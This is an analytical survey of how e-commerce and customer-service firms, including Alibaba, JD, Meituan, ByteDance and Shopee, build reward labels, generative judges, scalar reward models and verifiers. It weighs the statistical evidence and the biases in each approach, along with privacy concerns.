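The lead of eight decisions is small. With 373 items and scores near 80%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so another sample of the same size could easily move either one by that much. Because both models judged the same items, the strength of the evidence depends on how many decisions only one of them got right. A lead of eight would be statistically clear only if there were no more than about a dozen such decisions, which is unlikely when one model got 65 wrong and the other 73. Gemini was slightly ahead on behaviour and product categories absent from the training data, with 47 of 56 right against the other model's 45. It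 is safer to conclude that a model small enough for Alibaba to run itself roughly matched the best prompted model in the comparison.

Sun and colleagues put more weight on the gap between E-GenRM and the scalar model trained from the same base model on the same shopping pairs. The gap is 16.35 points, far too large to be chance, and they take it as support for judging by written criteria. But Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a scalar model, and it beat the shopping-trained one by more than 10 points with less than a third of the parameters and no training on Taobao's pairs. It was trained on a large general collection of preference pairs that people and AI models curated together. So scalar scoring can do fairly well on these decisions, and a few thousand pairs from shopping logs may be too few to train a scalar model well. E-GenRM learned much more from each pair because it was also trained on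 the teacher's written reasons.

The benchmark is also partly circular, because the experts saw the shopper's later behaviour before deciding which response was better. This told them things about the shopper that they would otherwise have had to guess, but it also means that the purchase influenced both the training labels and the test answers. A high score therefore shows that E-GenRM can predict the choices of experts who know what the shopper went on to do, but not that the purchase was a good guide to which response was better.

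The team also tested the model on Shopping Reasoning Bench, which other researchers built from 525 shopping missions with criteria written by experts. The models only had to write the criteria for a good answer. The larger E-GenRM scored 72.53 for similarity in meaning to the experts' criteria, close to the best proprietary result of 72.78 and well above the 63.08 that its base model reached with the best prompting method. The scoring did not use purchases, so the result is better evidence that E-GenRM learned what shoppers generally care about than that it weighs those concerns correctly for a particular person.

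### In the live assistant

The team used E-GenRM to train Taobao's Omni-Shop Agent, which handles over 100,000 queries a day. For comparison, it trained the same agent with Gemini-3.8-Flash as the judge, after calibrating Gemini with experts. A separate company model then scored the results from 0 to 1. With GRPO, the agent's overall score rose from 0.653 to 0.715 under Gemini and to 0.728 under E-GenRM, so the gain under Gemini was more than four-fifths of the gain under E-GenRM. With DPO, the agent scored 0.686 under Gemini and 0.705 under E-GenRM.

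E-GenRM's advantage over Gemini was mostly in the general quality of the responses. The purchase data and the close calls were meant to improve personalisation, but under GRPO the agent scored 0.529 on personalisation with E-GenRM and 0.528 with Gemini. The gap was slightly wider under DPO, at 0.505 with E-GenRM and 0.493 with Gemini, but the agent trained with Gemini chose more suitable products.

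In the 14-day A/B test, the gains in effective assistance (1.39 points, p = 0.043) and satisfaction (2.33 points, p = 0.008) were statistically significant. Card coverage, presumably the share of answers that show product cards, rose by 7.47 points. The time within which 99% of answers arrive fell by 17.88%, and shorter waits may explain part of the gain in satisfaction. Sun and colleagues don't describe how they trained the control version, so the test can't separate the effect of E-GenRM from that of further training with any competent judge. They also don't report whether people bought more or kept what they bought.

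### Does a purchase show what served the buyer?

E-GenRM's labels depend on the idea that working back from a purchase through the shopper's earlier behaviour reveals what would have been a good answer. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the retailer JD.com state more bluntly that purchases directly reflect whether a shopping agent has satisfied the user's needs.

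The agent ranks up to ten products and gets a larger reward the higher it places the one the user bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A badly formatted answer receives −1. After training on about 6,300 sessions from JD's assistant, the agent put the purchased product first in 41.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%.

JD's logs contained users' complaints as well as their purchases, and the team used another language model to judge whether a revised answer dealt with the complaint. Training on purchases alone raised the overall success rate from 54.4% to 56.8%. But in the 65 cases where users had explicitly pointed out that the agent had ignored a requirement, successes fell from 34 to 29, though the sample is small and the drop may be noise. Adding training on the complaints raised successes in those cases to 37 and the overall rate to 60.2%, so the complaints contained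 information that the purchases lacked.

One of the team's examples shows how hard it is to judge satisfaction from text. A user asked for clothes with same-day delivery, got a list marked for next-day delivery, and left. In its revised answer, the trained agent promised same-day delivery and recommended sets from two of the same brands. The judge marked the problem as solved. If these were the same products, the promise may have been false. E-GenRM's fact verifier is meant to catch such claims, but only if the delivery times are in its input.

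A purchase also happens too early to show whether the buyer will regret it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a person loses when the option they chose turns out worse than one they passed up. The buyer of grinder A may find after a week that it clogs and wish they had bought B, but A remains the right answer for E-GenRM. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) shows mathematically and in simulations that a system optimising measurable signals such as clicks and purchases can give users much less value than it could. It also finds that a patient platform can avoid most of that loss by showing popular products alongside riskier ones that a few people will love.

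Returns are the most obvious sign of a bad purchase, and in some categories they are very common. Yicai's *Online Sales of Women's Clothing in China Come Under Threat* cites industry insiders who put the average return rate for women's clothes at about 80%. In Jing Daily's *Alibaba reports rising e-commerce return rates amid market challenges* (2024), the founder of the clothing brand Inman put e-commerce return rates at up to 60%, while Alibaba's executives said that rates on Taobao and Tmall were below the industry average. Sellers have reason to stress the problem, but even at half those rates, buyers would be returning many of their purchases.

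Sun and colleagues don't describe a step for removing returned purchases. They exclude tasks in which the shopper bought both products, which will remove some returns because people often order two dresses to keep one. But a dress bought alone and sent back would still count as the preferred choice. Alibaba has data on refunds, since Tmall's president, Liu Bo, reported the 2025 festival's growth as GMV "net of refunds" in Alibaba's *Taobao and Tmall’s 11.11 Shopping Festival Delivers Solid Growth for Brands* (2025). The team could relabel the returned purchases, retrain the model and see whether its judgements change. A return wouldn't prove that the alternative was better, though, because both dresses might have fitted badly.

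### Choices the platform shaped

Shoppers choose among the products, prices and promotions that Taobao shows them. Tmall's promotions used to give a discount to anyone who spent above a threshold, even if they later returned part of the order. According to Fortune (2024), this encouraged people to order expensive items just to get the discount. Those purchases showed a preference for the discount.

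By the 2026 Singles' Day festival, Tmall had replaced the thresholds with direct price cuts, but prices still changed during the sale. *这届双十一，成也AI败也AI？* (TMT星球, 2026) quotes a shopper who paid for an item, saw its price drop by 400 yuan, couldn't get the difference back, and returned it to buy it again. That October, the China Consumers Association had warned people to consider whether they would use something before whether it looked cheap.

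Ranking also affects which products shoppers notice. Merchants pay for places in Taobao's search results, so a shopper may notice a product partly because the seller bid for the spot. *The Power of Rankings* partly supports Taobao's method. Using an experiment at the travel site Expedia, it finds that rankings change which offers people look at but don't change which of those offers they buy. If the same holds on Taobao, it is reasonable to compare the purchased product with one the shopper also considered, because position would no longer affect the choice between them. Comparing it with a random product from the catalogue would be much worse. However, the finding comes from travel bookings and doesn't cover coupons or delivery times. Taobao's method also leaves out every product the shopper never saw.

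USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) describes an experiment on about half a million Alibaba shoppers. For half of them, the home page made recommendations without using their personal data. Click-through on those recommendations was 75% lower than in the other half, and the value of purchases was 81% lower. The researchers conclude that personal data helps Alibaba match people with products they want. This supports using behaviour as evidence of taste, but the experiment also shows how strongly a purchase can depend on what the platform chooses to display.

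An assistant can also suggest the need itself. In 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一* (2026), Liu Bo said that AI was moving e-commerce from meeting demand to creating it. His example was a keen hiker with sore knees who asks a model for advice. The model suggests that the hiker may lack certain nutrients, and the hiker buys a supplement. Liu said that such recommendations lead to purchases much more often than general advertising does. A system that infers preferences from purchases would record that the hiker wanted the supplement and that the advice was good, whether or not the supplement helped the hiker's knees.

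This objection applies only partly to E-GenRM's first training data, because much of it comes from people who shopped without an assistant. That will change as more of them use one. Alibaba launched a Qwen-powered assistant inside the Taobao app in May 2026 (Alibaba, 2026), and a team that repeats the exercise next year will find more purchases that an assistant encouraged. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains why this is a problem for any system that keeps learning from its users. After a few rounds, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned what people like, people have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

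Every shopping task in E-GenRM's training set also ends in a purchase, so the set has no examples of a shopper who compared five grinders and made a sensible decision to keep the old one. An assistant trained with E-GenRM has little chance to learn when to advise against buying. JD's team did keep conversations that ended without a sale, but only for the part of its training that used complaints.

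### Consent and privacy

A month of searches and purchases can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or money trouble. Sun and colleagues don't discuss consent or privacy, including whether shoppers knew that the company would use their behaviour this way, whether anyone could opt out, or whether the team removed identifying details. Alibaba may have covered these points in its terms of service or in an internal review, but the paper mentions neither.

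The omission is more serious because Alibaba used another company's model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as the teacher and gave it customers' translated shopping histories to base its judgements on. The paper doesn't say where that model ran or what happened to the data afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give a little more detail about JD's logs, which they say they anonymised and sampled at random from a fixed period, but they don't mention asking the users either.

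## Turning customer-service standards into labels and a judge

Customer-service conversations rarely end in an outcome as clear as a purchase. A customer who stops typing may have received a refund or given up. But service companies have written rules on refunds, compensation and tone, and employees who can tell a good reply from a bad one. Meituan used both to train WOWService, which by October 2025 was answering questions in the Meituan app about late deliveries, refunds and invoices.

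### From bad replies to preference pairs

Meituan improves the model in a repeating cycle. Operations staff look for bad replies and work out what they have in common. They then write an inspection rule, either a text search for simple patterns or a language-model prompt for problems that take judgement to spot. After testing the rule on edge cases, the team runs it over fresh replies from the model to find more examples. Annotators, models and automatic rules label the results, which the team turns into preference pairs to train the model with DPO. Before deploying the new version, the team runs regression tests to check that it still handles older cases.

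Suppose a model's reply includes a request for an order number the customer has already given. Staff could write a rule that flags any request for information already in the conversation. The flagged reply becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, and a reply that uses the order number becomes the preferred half.

Some of the preferred replies come from a rewriting model that removes repetition and awkward wording. The team uses it when the solution is correct but the conversation is clumsy or the customer is dissatisfied. The team excludes replies with a wrong solution, so these preference pairs teach the customer-service model how to express a correct solution, not how to find one. Training on both these pairs and good replies cut the repetition rate from 45.12% to 20.27%.

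The table shows how often the model handled known problem cases properly before and after the latest round of DPO.

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not clarifying what the customer wants | 34.52% | 40.70% |
| Asking for information it already has | 73.68% | 78.94% |
| False or unsupported statements | 85.00% | 97.50% |
| Repeating the same script | 89.54% | 98.25% |
| Incorrect solutions | 65.51% | 100.00% |
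| Failure to pay due compensation | 27.77% | 29.62% |
| Ignoring a clear signal to compensate | 76.36% | 81.50% |
| Not moving the case forward | 83.41% | 100.00% |

Results improved most on the tests for incorrect solutions and least on those for unpaid compensation. Meituan gives no sample sizes, but the percentages suggest that some of the tests were small. The figures for incorrect solutions match a rise from 19 to 29 successes out of 29, and those for unpaid compensation match a rise from 15 to 16 out of 54. If those were the sample sizes, DPO fixed ten wrong solutions and one missed payment. A perfect score on 29 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

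The model did much better when the system signaled that compensation was due. Without that signal, it has to check the facts of an order against the compensation rules, and a preference pair can show it one case where compensation was due without showing what separates that case from those where it wasn't. Some agents can offer little even when compensation is due. The food-delivery agent in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), for example, can give vouchers but not refunds.

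### A judge with yes-or-no criteria

DPO learns from existing preference pairs, but for reinforcement learning Meituan also needed to score the model's new replies. It could check some of them against a standard answer. For complex instructions without one, it adopted a critique-tuning method from DeepSeek.

For ordinary conversation, the simplest reward was similarity to a reference reply. Meituan measured similarity with BGE, a model that turns text into vectors so that software can compare meanings. In one version, a similarity of 0.65 or less earns a reward of 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 or more earns 1, and the reward rises along a curve in between. This method is easy to compute but crude, because it can give a low score to a good reply that takes a different approach from the reference. It may also give a high score to "your refund will arrive in 30 days" when the reference promises three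 days.

The team therefore trained a generative reward model to judge conversations. It rejected the Bradley–Terry approach because that needs a lot of data, and the team had a limited number of labelled conversations. The scalar model that Sun and colleagues trained on a few thousand shopping pairs did poorly, which fits this reasoning, but Meituan has not published a comparison of the two approaches on its own data.

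The judge divides a conversation into three stages, each with its own criteria, because a good opening requires different things from a good ending. It scores each criterion 0 or 1, and the system combines these into a score between 0 and 1. If a stage had five equally weighted criteria and a reply met four, it would earn 0.8. Meituan hasn't said whether the criteria are weighted equally. If they are, a cold tone could lower the score as much as a wrong refund amount.

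After training, the judge agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

### When almost every label is positive

Most of the human labels were positive, and the judge learned to approve too much. To correct this, the team gave different rewards and penalties to the four possible outcomes on each criterion:

| | Judge rejects | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is bad | +r₀₀ | −r₀₁ |
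| Reply is good | −r₁₀ | +r₁₁ |

Meituan sets these values separately for each task and hasn't published them. For example, suppose 90% of replies are good and all four values are 1. A judge that approves everything averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. A more careful judge that catches half the bad replies and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones averages 0.81, which is barely higher.

Now let a wrong approval cost 9. The judge that approves everything earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, while the careful judge earns 0.41. The penalty also changes how sure a judge must be before approving:

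approve if P(reply is good) > (r₀₀ + r₀₁) / (r₀₀ + r₀₁ + r₁₀ + r₁₁)

With equal values, the threshold is 50%. With a penalty of 9, it rises to 10/12, or 83%, so the judge should reject a reply that has an 80% chance of being good. The judge will then catch more bad replies but also reject more good ones.

Whether the penalty has this effect depends on the training algorithm, which Meituan doesn't name. With GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty. Suppose the judge assesses one bad reply four times on a single criterion and rejects it only once. The advantages are +1.73 for the rejection and −0.58 for each approval, whether the penalty for a wrong approval is 1 or 9. The larger penalty would still matter if the system added up the scores for several criteria before dividing, or if it skipped the division.

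Having mostly positive labels also makes the 85% agreement hard to interpret. If 90% of the test labels were positive, a judge that approved everything would agree with the annotators 90% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns against choosing judges by plain accuracy for this reason. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good replies the judge approves and the share of bad replies it rejects, so a judge that approved everything would score only 50%. Meituan doesn't report either share or say whether it measured the agreement before or after the correction.

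Judges that nobody has trained on skewed labels can have the same problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on students' programs. They typically approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with human experts about 91% of the time, even though its balanced accuracy would be only about 60%. Combining the judges helped a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%.

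*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when a judge learns from examples in its prompt. The judge's approval rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus when most of the examples were approvals, but stayed close to the consensus when most were rejections. The experiment used questions about videos and didn't involve training, but it suggests that excessive approval is the error to check for first.

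### What the trained judge changed

Meituan compared service models trained with different rewards. A "bottom-line issue" in its results is presumably a breach of a rule the company treats as absolute.

| Reward used in training | Full-score rate | Usability rate | Bottom-line issues | Accuracy | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (BGE) | 62.86% | 65% | 0% | 79.09% | 78.57% |
| Similarity (BGE) with offline training | 65.71% | 67.86% | 0% | 78.3% | 75.71% |
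| Untrained judge | 53.8% | 63.1% | 3.1% | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained judge | 69.28% | 70% | 0% | 85.15% | 72.14% |

Using an untrained judge was worse than using no judge. The model's full-score rate was 9 points lower than with the similarity reward, and the model made serious errors that it had not made with that reward. Training the judge removed those errors and raised accuracy to 85.15%, but the solution rate was still lower than with the similarity reward (72.14% compared with 78.57%).

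Meituan doesn't define accuracy or solution rate, but accuracy probably covers only the cases in which the model offered a solution. The percentages fit 140 test cases for each model, except the one trained with the untrained judge, where they fit 130. With those totals, the accuracy figures from the top row to the bottom match 87 of 110, 83 of 106, 72 of 91 and 86 of 101, and each denominator is the number of cases counted in that model's solution rate.

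If that is right, the trained judge didn't help the model solve more problems. The model gave 86 correct solutions, compared with 87 under the similarity reward. It gave 15 wrong solutions instead of 23, but left 39 customers without a solution instead of 30. Holding back a doubtful answer helps customers if a human agent takes over, but not if the conversation ends.

A strict judge could have encouraged this caution, because a model can avoid rejection by not committing itself. Meituan does not report testing the judge with and without the penalties, so the cause is uncertain. With only 140 cases, the gaps of about six points in the full-score and solution rates could also be due to chance.

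The company has not published live results for this judge, but it reports a live comparison for its telephone service, where it trained the model on rewritten replies with a similarity reward. The resolution rate was 52.0% in the test group and 46.6% in the control group, with more than 13,000 conversations in each. However, the groups may have had different mixes of problems, since the test group had 3,589 conversations about order fulfilment and the control group had only 2,301.

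### ByteDance's rubrics

Meituan's judge applies fixed criteria to each stage of a conversation, whereas ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, generates new criteria for each request. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained OlaMind, a model that answers users' questions about their accounts, content and livestreams.

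In OlaMind, a language model reads the service policy and several reference replies of mixed quality, written by three other models, then writes 8 to 16 criteria with weights of 1 to 5 for good behaviour and −1 or −2 for faults. A judge uses this rubric to give a new reply an overall score from 1 to 5. The judge weighs the criteria informally, so a reader can't recalculate its score from the rubric. E-GenRM instead multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results.

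The criteria follow company procedure closely. When a user asks for help getting an account unbanned, the policy requires the model to have the user choose a penalty record first. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to doing only that and −2 to violations such as explaining the reason for the penalty. The rule makes some sense because the model can't explain a penalty properly until the user has identified it. But a correct guess at the reason would lose marks even though it gives the user more information.

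Other parts of the reward protect the company more directly. One penalises "critical business risks", which include making promises the platform can't keep, insulting merchants and admitting that the platform is liable. In ByteDance's risk benchmark, 618 of the 1,000 conversations involve liability. Gao and colleagues define this error as implying that the platform is at fault or legally responsible, with no exception for cases in which it is, so a truthful admission could receive the same penalty as a false one.

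Removing the rubric had a modest effect, lowering OlaMind's overall benchmark score from 83.64 to 81.88 and its score for using tools correctly from 4.11 to 3.90 out of 5. The penalties had larger effects on the faults they targeted. Removing the risk penalty raised the rate of business risks from 8.7% to 16.2%, and removing the penalty for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) raised their rate from 19.7% to 32.7%.

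The order of training also mattered. In the first round of reinforcement learning, ByteDance rewarded service quality without these two penalties. Dialogue quality reached 4.25 out of 5, but the model hallucinated in 38.1% of replies in the hallucination test, compared with 23.7% for the original model. The second round added the penalties, and the hallucination rate fell to 19.7% while dialogue quality fell to 4.03. When the team applied the full reward from the start, the model did worse overall and hallucinated in 25.4% of replies.

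ByteDance's OlaMind scores well above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (70.58) on the benchmark, but the comparison favours OlaMind. The benchmark measures the same qualities that OlaMind was rewarded for in training. In addition, a single unnamed commercial model served as OlaMind's starting point, wrote some of the reference replies and judged three of the benchmark's dimensions. However, human experts largely agreed with that judge's rankings on 200 sampled cases.

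The live test is better evidence, because users marked whether the system had resolved their problem. Across 14,100 community-support sessions, the resolution rate rose by 28.92% and transfers to human staff fell by 6.08%. Gao and colleagues don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The rise in resolutions makes it less likely that transfers fell because the system had made human staff harder to reach.

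### Rewards inside the training text

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MindFlow+*, describe a method that needs no separate reward model during training. The researchers come from Xiaoduo AI Lab in Shanghai and the University of Dayton in Ohio. Their training data pairs each customer request with several replies and puts a score before each reply, such as 1 for a preferred reply or 0 for a poor one. The scores come from human preferences or automatic measures of relevance, factual accuracy and coherence. The model then learns to predict the text by ordinary fine-tuning, with this loss:

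loss = −Σ log P(reply | requests and scores so far, earlier replies)

The model therefore learns what good and poor replies look like, and a developer can ask for a good one by supplying a score of 1. The method borrows this idea from Decision Transformer, an earlier system that treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. When the score came after the customer's request, the 7-billion-parameter model produced acceptable replies to 72.67% of test requests, compared with 48.00% when the score came before.

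The experiments also show the risk of training a model to copy staff. A model trained on service logs with examples of tool use gave acceptable replies only 14.00% of the time, compared with 58.00% for a version trained on the logs with background information but no tools. Gong and colleagues attribute the low rate to the many replies in the logs such as "please wait" and "I can't help with that", which the model imitated. Training with the scores but no tools gave 72.67%, and training with both gave 94.00%.

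The team's measure, the AI Contribution Ratio, divides the number of acceptable AI messages by all messages from AI and staff. Each of these results equals a whole number out of the 150 test requests, so the ratio here seems to be just the share of the model's replies that the judge accepted. The judge was another language model, which the team had calibrated against a small set of human scores. All 150 requests came from one shop. In a second shop the model scored 90.00%, but on only 30 conversations.

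MindFlow+ is simpler to train than WOWService or OlaMind because it needs no judge to score new replies as the model learns. Without a judge, however, it can't detect new faults that appear during training, so someone has to find them, label examples and retrain the model, much as Meituan's staff do in their DPO cycle.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) instead treats poor staff replies as unreliable references and penalizes specific faults, including missing tool calls, misleading explanations of delays, poor delivery of bad news and privacy violations. A judge flags most of these, fixed checks cover privacy, and each flag has a weight. When only these faults count, the penalty is the sum of the weights up to a maximum of 1, so a reply at the maximum loses nothing more for further violations. Several of the criteria protect customers from misleading replies or privacy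 violations, whereas ByteDance's rule on liability mainly protects the platform. The team tested the criteria only as a group, so the effect of each one is unknown.

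## Choosing between a scoring model, a judging model and fixed rules

Once a team has labels, it has to decide what will score the policy's outputs during training. A scalar model is fast but gives no reasons. A generative model, or judge, can evaluate an answer in writing but takes longer. A verifier, which applies fixed rules, is the most predictable option, but someone has to specify the right answer or format in advance. For their large reasoning models, Meituan uses all three, while Shopee uses verifiers and a judge. Both companies choose among them based on the task.

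### Meituan's division of labour

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how Meituan rewarded a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing and general-knowledge questions, Meituan used a reward model that gives each answer a single score. It trained this scorer from LongCat's own fine-tuned checkpoint, saved before reinforcement learning, using preferences labelled jointly by people and models. The scorer starts with much of the knowledge of the model it scores, but it may also share its weaknesses. It receives only the final answer, so it can't lower a good answer's score for bad reasoning.

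For science and mathematics, a judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and decides whether the policy's answer is correct. For code, a cluster of servers runs the programs against tests. If the test system itself fails, training ignores that sample.

Meituan compared three ways of checking answers on a test set labelled by people:

| Method | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers |
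|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 80.9% | 191 |
| Judge that outputs only "true" or "false" | 94.0% | 60 |
| Judge that reasons first | 98.8% | 12 |

Rules can fail when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form, such as (a + b)(a − b) where the reference has a² − b². Replacing the rules with a model that wrote no reasoning brought most of the improvement. Adding reasoning then removed four-fifths of the remaining errors. Meituan doesn't give the size of the test set or separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections. Wrong approvals are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge mistakenly accepts.

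### Training a judge to reason

Meituan cites work by its own researchers for the method behind this judge. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) took mathematics problems with known answers, had several models attempt them, and labelled each attempt right or wrong. Their judge sees the problem and the attempt but not the answer, and predicts the label. Because each prediction can be checked against the label, a team can train a judge in much the same way as it trains a model to solve equations.

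The researchers first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on judgements written by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those whose verdict matched the label. Adding ordinary problem-solving examples raised its accuracy as a judge from 76.2% to 77.1%, a small sign that solving problems and judging solutions draw on the same skill. They then used GRPO with this reward:

reward = correctness − max(0, (length − expected length) / (maximum length − expected length))

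Correctness is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. If the expected length is 4,000 tokens and the maximum is 12,000, a correct judgement of 8,000 tokens scores 0.5. The length penalty discourages long judgements, which take more compute to produce.

The test set has 3,740 attempts, half of them correct. Scalar models classified between 55.1% and 66.6% correctly, even though the researchers chose the best cut-off score for each. General models prompted to judge without extended reasoning reached at most 69.1%, reasoning models reached 73.7% to 78.8%, and the best Libra judge reached 81.7%. The 98.8% for LongCat's judge isn't comparable, because that judge had the reference answer to compare against.

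Without a reference, the judge approved too much, as Meituan's customer-service judge did before its correction. The best Libra judge rejected 11% of the correct attempts but approved 25% of the wrong ones. At those error rates, if a policy solved only a fifth of a set of hard problems, more than half of the attempts the judge approved would be wrong.

Even so, the labels were useful for training. Zhou and colleagues had the judge label a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts without reference answers, then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 39.2% to 43.3%.

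The benefit of reasoning depended on what the judge was comparing. On a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, a more general version of Libra scored 77.3%, compared with 63.0% for the best scalar model. Its lead was much smaller on a benchmark of human preferences, at 66.5% to 61.0%. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, a scalar model from Skywork scored slightly higher than Libra, at 94.3% to 92.9%. These results give some support to Meituan's decision to keep a scalar model for writing.

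### Shopee's checks and three-way verdicts

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), by Shopee's language-model team, applies a similar division to shopping, but without a scalar model. The team's CompassMax-V3-Thinking model earns its e-commerce rewards in three ways:

- **Choices:** The team turns tasks such as choosing a category or brand into multiple-choice questions. A keyword check that works across languages matches the answer to an option and gives 1 or 0.
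- **Extraction:** When the model pulls out product attributes or the parts of an address, it has to write them in JSON, a structured text format. A program checks that the format is valid, the required fields are present and the values are right, and it can give partial credit.
- **Open answers:** A judge with 8 billion parameters compares the answer with a reference and decides whether it is better, similar or worse. Better and similar answers earn 1, and worse ones earn 0.

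Shopee also rewards calls to software tools. A program awards points for the right tool, the right parameter names and the right values, then rescales the total:

tool reward = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

Suppose the model should look up a delivery time using a product number and a postcode. It picks the right tool and both parameter names but gets the postcode wrong. It earns 3 of 4 points, which becomes a reward of 1.5 on a scale of −3 to 3, plus 1 for correct formatting. Partial credit helps a weak model learn, but here it gives a fairly high reward to a call that returns the delivery time for the wrong place.

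The team used the judge instead of a Bradley–Terry model partly because of a problem it calls advantage flipping. GRPO discourages any response that scores below its group's average. Suppose four responses score 1.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.0, so the average is 2.0. If the middle two are almost equally good, a small scoring error can put the better one at 1.9 and the worse one at 2.1. Training then pushes the policy away from the better response. Under the three-way scheme, the judge would probably rate both middle responses as similar to the reference and give each a 1.

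The drawback of this stability is that an answer far better than the reference gets the same reward as one that only matches it. Once every response to a request matches the reference, they all get a reward of 1, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The quality of the references therefore limits how far this reward can improve the policy.

To build the judge, Shopee added 19,000 e-commerce examples and 6,000 labelled ties to an existing collection of general preference data. On the company's own test set, the judge was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 64.3% for its previous scalar model, which was based on Skywork's. On ties, the judge scored 98.8% and the scalar model 51.2%. The comparison favours the judge because the team had trained it to recognise ties, while a scalar model almost never gives two answers exactly the same number.

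The effect on the finished model was smaller. CompassMax-V3-Thinking averaged 85.79 on Shopee's in-house shopping benchmark, compared with 85.14 for the company's earlier model. Its score for inferring relationships between product tags rose from 67.00 to 74.33, but it did slightly worse on several other tasks, including classifying what a search is for. The two models' earlier training also differed, so the small gain may not come from the rewards.

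### Kakao's single scorer

Kakao trained several versions of Kanana's Bradley–Terry reward model on its own preference data and public data. It used a benchmark judge to choose between them in a best-of-N test because, as *Kanana* explains, the reward model should assess the policy's own responses in line with the benchmark's criteria. Kakao's chat benchmarks use GPT-4o as the judge. So although the reward model outputs only a number, a judge of this kind helped determine which version the company kept.

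Training a small scoring model on a large judge's outputs is a sensible way to apply some of the judge's standards without running the large model each time. But the small model can also pick up the judge's preferences for, say, length or layout. In that case, a better benchmark score would be weak evidence that users like the result.

Kakao's preference data covered code, mathematics, instruction-following, general chat and safety, so its single scoring model had to handle tasks that Meituan would give to separate checks. Kakao found that preference training mostly refined the model's tone and manner. The largest Kanana model beat much larger models on LogicKor, a Korean chat benchmark, but scored 57.82 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 81.90 for a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size. The scoring model may have contributed to that gap but can't explain all of it, because Kanana was already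 behind Qwen on a mathematics benchmark before any of this training.

### One question under each reward

Suppose a shopper asks whether a charger is powerful enough for a laptop. The product page lists 65 watts, and the laptop needs 100. The fixed check tests for the answer "no", and the judging model is given the reference answer that the charger is too weak to run the laptop at full speed. The scoring model's scalar scores below are invented but plausible.

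| Answer | Fixed check | Scalar model | Judge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's a fast charger that suits all major laptops." | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| "No. It supplies 65 watts and your laptop needs 100." | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| "It will charge the laptop, but slowly. For heavy work, choose the 100-watt version." | 0 | 2.4 | 1 |

The fixed check rejects the false answer, but it also rejects the most helpful one because that answer doesn't contain the expected word. The scalar model scores the helpful answer highly but scores the false answer above the blunt, correct one, which could happen if annotators had tended to favour friendly, confident replies. The judge accepts both correct answers, but under Shopee's scheme it doesn't reward the policy more for the more helpful one.

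None of them would detect an error on the product page. If the seller had listed 100 watts by mistake, the expected answer would be "yes", and both the check and the judge would reward the false reply. Finding the mistake would require outside evidence, such as buyer complaints or a test of the charger.

### What each form costs

| | Scalar model | Generative judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually many preference pairs | Labelled judgements, often with reference answers | A right answer or a rule for each task |
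| Computing and delay | One pass over the response | A written judgement for each response or pair | Very little for text; many servers for code |
| Inspection | A number without reasons | Written reasons, which may not explain the verdict | Rules that engineers can read and test |
| Best suited to | Taste, tone and fast ranking | Open answers and different wordings of the same answer | Categories, data fields and working code |

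The amount of data a judge needs depends on what else it learns from. E-GenRM beat a scalar model trained on the same few thousand shopping pairs, but it had also learned from a stronger model's written reasons. A verifier needs no training, but its reference answers can take a lot of work to prepare. Meituan had several models solve each science question and dropped questions where the models' majority answer disagreed with the reference.

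A judging model's delay may slow training less than expected. Shopee tested its system on 256 Nvidia H100 processors with responses of 32,000 tokens. Scoring each response as soon as it was finished cut reward-stage time by about 85%, but total training speed rose only from 1.16 to 1.17 times the baseline because writing the responses took most of the time. Speeding up the routine conversion of the model's output into text before scoring had already helped far more.

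Delay matters much more while a user is waiting. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that identifies each item by a short sequence of codes. At each step in the sequence, a small scoring component estimates the chance that the user will click, watch for a long time, follow or send a gift. It learns from recorded behaviour, without preference pairs. A judge that wrote out its reasons at every step would be far too slow, and the reasons would add little when the target is whether someone clicks.

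A judge's written reasons also make it easier for engineers to find its mistakes, which is one reason Meituan gives for using them. But training usually rewards only the verdict, not the explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge has to produce a score for each criterion and, where possible, the value it extracted from the response, such as a number. Training checks these fields against the judgements of several frontier models but doesn't check the free-form reasoning. An engineer can verify the extracted value, but the reasoning may not accurately explain why the judge gave its score.

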